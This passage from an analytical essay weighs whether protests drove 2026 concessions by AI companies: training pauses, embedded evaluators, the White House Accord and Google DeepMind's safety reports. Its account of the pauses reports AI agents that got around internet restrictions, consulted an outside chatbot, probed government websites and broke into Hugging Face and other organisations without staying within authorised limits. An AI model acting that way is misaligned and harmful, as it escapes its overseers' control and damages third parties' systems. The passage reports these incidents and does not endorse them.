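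The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Soon afterwards, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

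In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The companies cited incidents in which their own systems had attacked other people's computers. These attacks exposed them to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, as well as to whatever the agents might do next. Pausing some kinds of training for a few weeks while still selling existing products costs far less than the $5 billion we assumed for a halt of several months, so it was worthwhile for OpenAI even without an outside threat.

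They were probably thinking about regulators too. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had begun investigating the leading AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A company under investigation has a reason to be seen acting quickly. But this is an inference from timing, and the company's own account explains its actions without it.

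The pauses were also easy to reverse and applied only to the companies that announced them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its delayed training run restarted.

### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to proceed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei, according to the news agency ANI. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

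The most direct reason Amodei gave was that recursive self-improvement had started to happen across the industry. A chief executive who believes that AI systems are beginning to build their successors has a reason to want outside inspectors and slower rivals, even if no one is protesting.

His staff were another source of pressure. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, and employees also raised concerns in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Senior researchers are expensive to replace, so staff have far more power over a company than marchers do. The shared phrase suggests that executives and employees were having the same argument, though it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

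Rivalry explains why Amodei offered the evaluators at once and left the slowdown for later. Evaluators take up some of Anthropic's time and reduce its secrecy, but the company could lose customers if it slowed down alone, so he made that step depend on others. Protesters such as Zack Davis have given the same reason for a joint pause, but Amodei could have reached it by looking at his own competitors.

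The promise of better access for evaluators is also the closest thing in the frontier cases to a reward for moderates, because it went to organisations that want outside testing. The groups that wanted a halt got an essay that partly agreed with them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump described the arrangement as companies policing themselves. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

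The accord has several features of self-regulation meant to forestall a law. Its commitments are weaker than those a strict law would impose, most of the leading American developers joined, and it came five weeks before an election in which a party more willing to regulate could win Congress. The experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that broad participation makes such agreements good at reducing demand for legislation.

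It is hard to identify a law that the voluntary accord was supposed to forestall. Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails two weeks earlier, so a federal law looked unlikely while he could veto it. New York had already passed the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 2027 and which the accord doesn't repeal. OpenAI had publicly called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. A company trying only to prevent a law wouldn't usually campaign for one, though companies sometimes ask for regulation because they expect to influence it or because one national law would be easier to comply with than fifty state laws.

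The president may have gained the most. A signed accord let him show worried voters that he had done something about AI without restricting it, though his party still lost both houses of Congress. The White House had used the same method in March, and its *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) credited him with the companies' promise to pay for power. If he did gain the most, the main preemptive concession came from a politician who feared losing votes, and the companies gave up little to supply it.

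If the accord was meant to reduce demand for a law, we should see legislators lose interest over the next year. The March pledge is a bad sign for the companies, because a committee voted unanimously for a binding version within five months of it.

### Google DeepMind's missing report

A much smaller case involves a demand that protesters could realistically win. In 2024, Google signed international commitments to be open about how it tests its most capable models. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short report in April and a fuller one at the end of that month.

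PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 30 June. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. They wanted Google to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and name the outside bodies that tested its models. Google told TIME that it was meeting its commitments.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety report within days, along with a separate assessment of the model's most serious risks. It also named several outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute. This was much of what the letter had asked for.

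PauseAI can reasonably claim some credit. Its demand was specific and easy for Google to meet. Parliamentarians had repeated it, so the company knew that somebody would check the next release. The pressure also didn't depend on the size of the crowd, since sixty legislators' signatures probably worried Google more than several hundred marchers would have.

However, Google had already published the fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro two months before the protest, after journalists noticed in April that it was missing. Google also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer. The code requires developers of the most capable models to document their safety work for regulators, and publishing a version of that document takes little extra work. Google never said that PauseAI had changed Google's practice, and the public record does not show how much influence the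 letter had compared with European law.

### Did protest contribute?

The following table compares the main cases.

| Concession | Who received it | Cost the elite was probably avoiding | Who gives that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft pays for its data centres' power | Electricity customers and host towns | Refused permits, public anger | Microsoft |
| Texas pauses grid connections | Residents and voters | Lost votes, perhaps strain on the grid | Outsiders, from the timing |
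| OpenAI's data centre promises | Host towns | Refused permits, stricter state rules | Partly OpenAI |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No outside group | More attacks by the companies' own agents | The companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers | Loss of control over AI, perhaps resignations and regulation | Amodei on control, outsiders on the rest |
| White House Accord | Trump, and voters worried about AI | Lost votes, perhaps a binding law | Outsiders |
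| Google's fuller safety reports | Parliamentarians and the public | Embarrassment, trouble with regulators | Outsiders |

Protest clearly contributed to the data centre concessions, since companies and reporters both say so and residents could block permits. Protest may have influenced frontier development more slowly. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its rule on pausing. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In March, protesters rallied outside its offices to ask Amodei to commit to a pause. By September, he was publicly calling for a slower pace, and two rival chief executives had agreed with him.

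This is close to what Michaël Trazzi hoped to achieve with his hunger strike a year earlier. By September 2026, activists had spent three years asking for a pause, and journalists had been asking executives about one. This may have made the idea easier for Amodei to voice and for Altman to endorse. Voters' anger about data centres may have added to the pressure. Gil reports in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* that Altman wrote on election night that keeping people in control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

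But Altman had endorsed Amodei's argument seven weeks before the election, and none of these leaders promised to stop. The companies' actions also followed their own incidents much more closely than they followed protests. The March rally brought no pause, while the break-in at Hugging Face brought one within weeks. Hundreds of people marched past OpenAI's offices on 11 July, the same day that its agents began their attack, so someone who knew only about the march and the August pause might think the march had worked.

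The concessions also seem too large for protest to have been the main cause. The protests did the companies very little harm, yet the companies gave up weeks of training and some of their secrecy, and delayed a product. Their own agents, their staff and the FTC could each have harmed them far more. If no pause group had protested in 2026, OpenAI would almost certainly still have paused after Hugging Face, and Anthropic would probably still have invited the evaluators in. It is harder to say whether Amodei would have called publicly for a slower industry.

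The FTC's investigation, and another that Senator Josh Hawley opened in September, may eventually produce better evidence. If investigators publish executives' messages about the protesters, we could learn whether they saw the protesters as a danger, an embarrassment or a problem for others to handle, much as the cabinet papers revealed what worried ministers in Northern Ireland.
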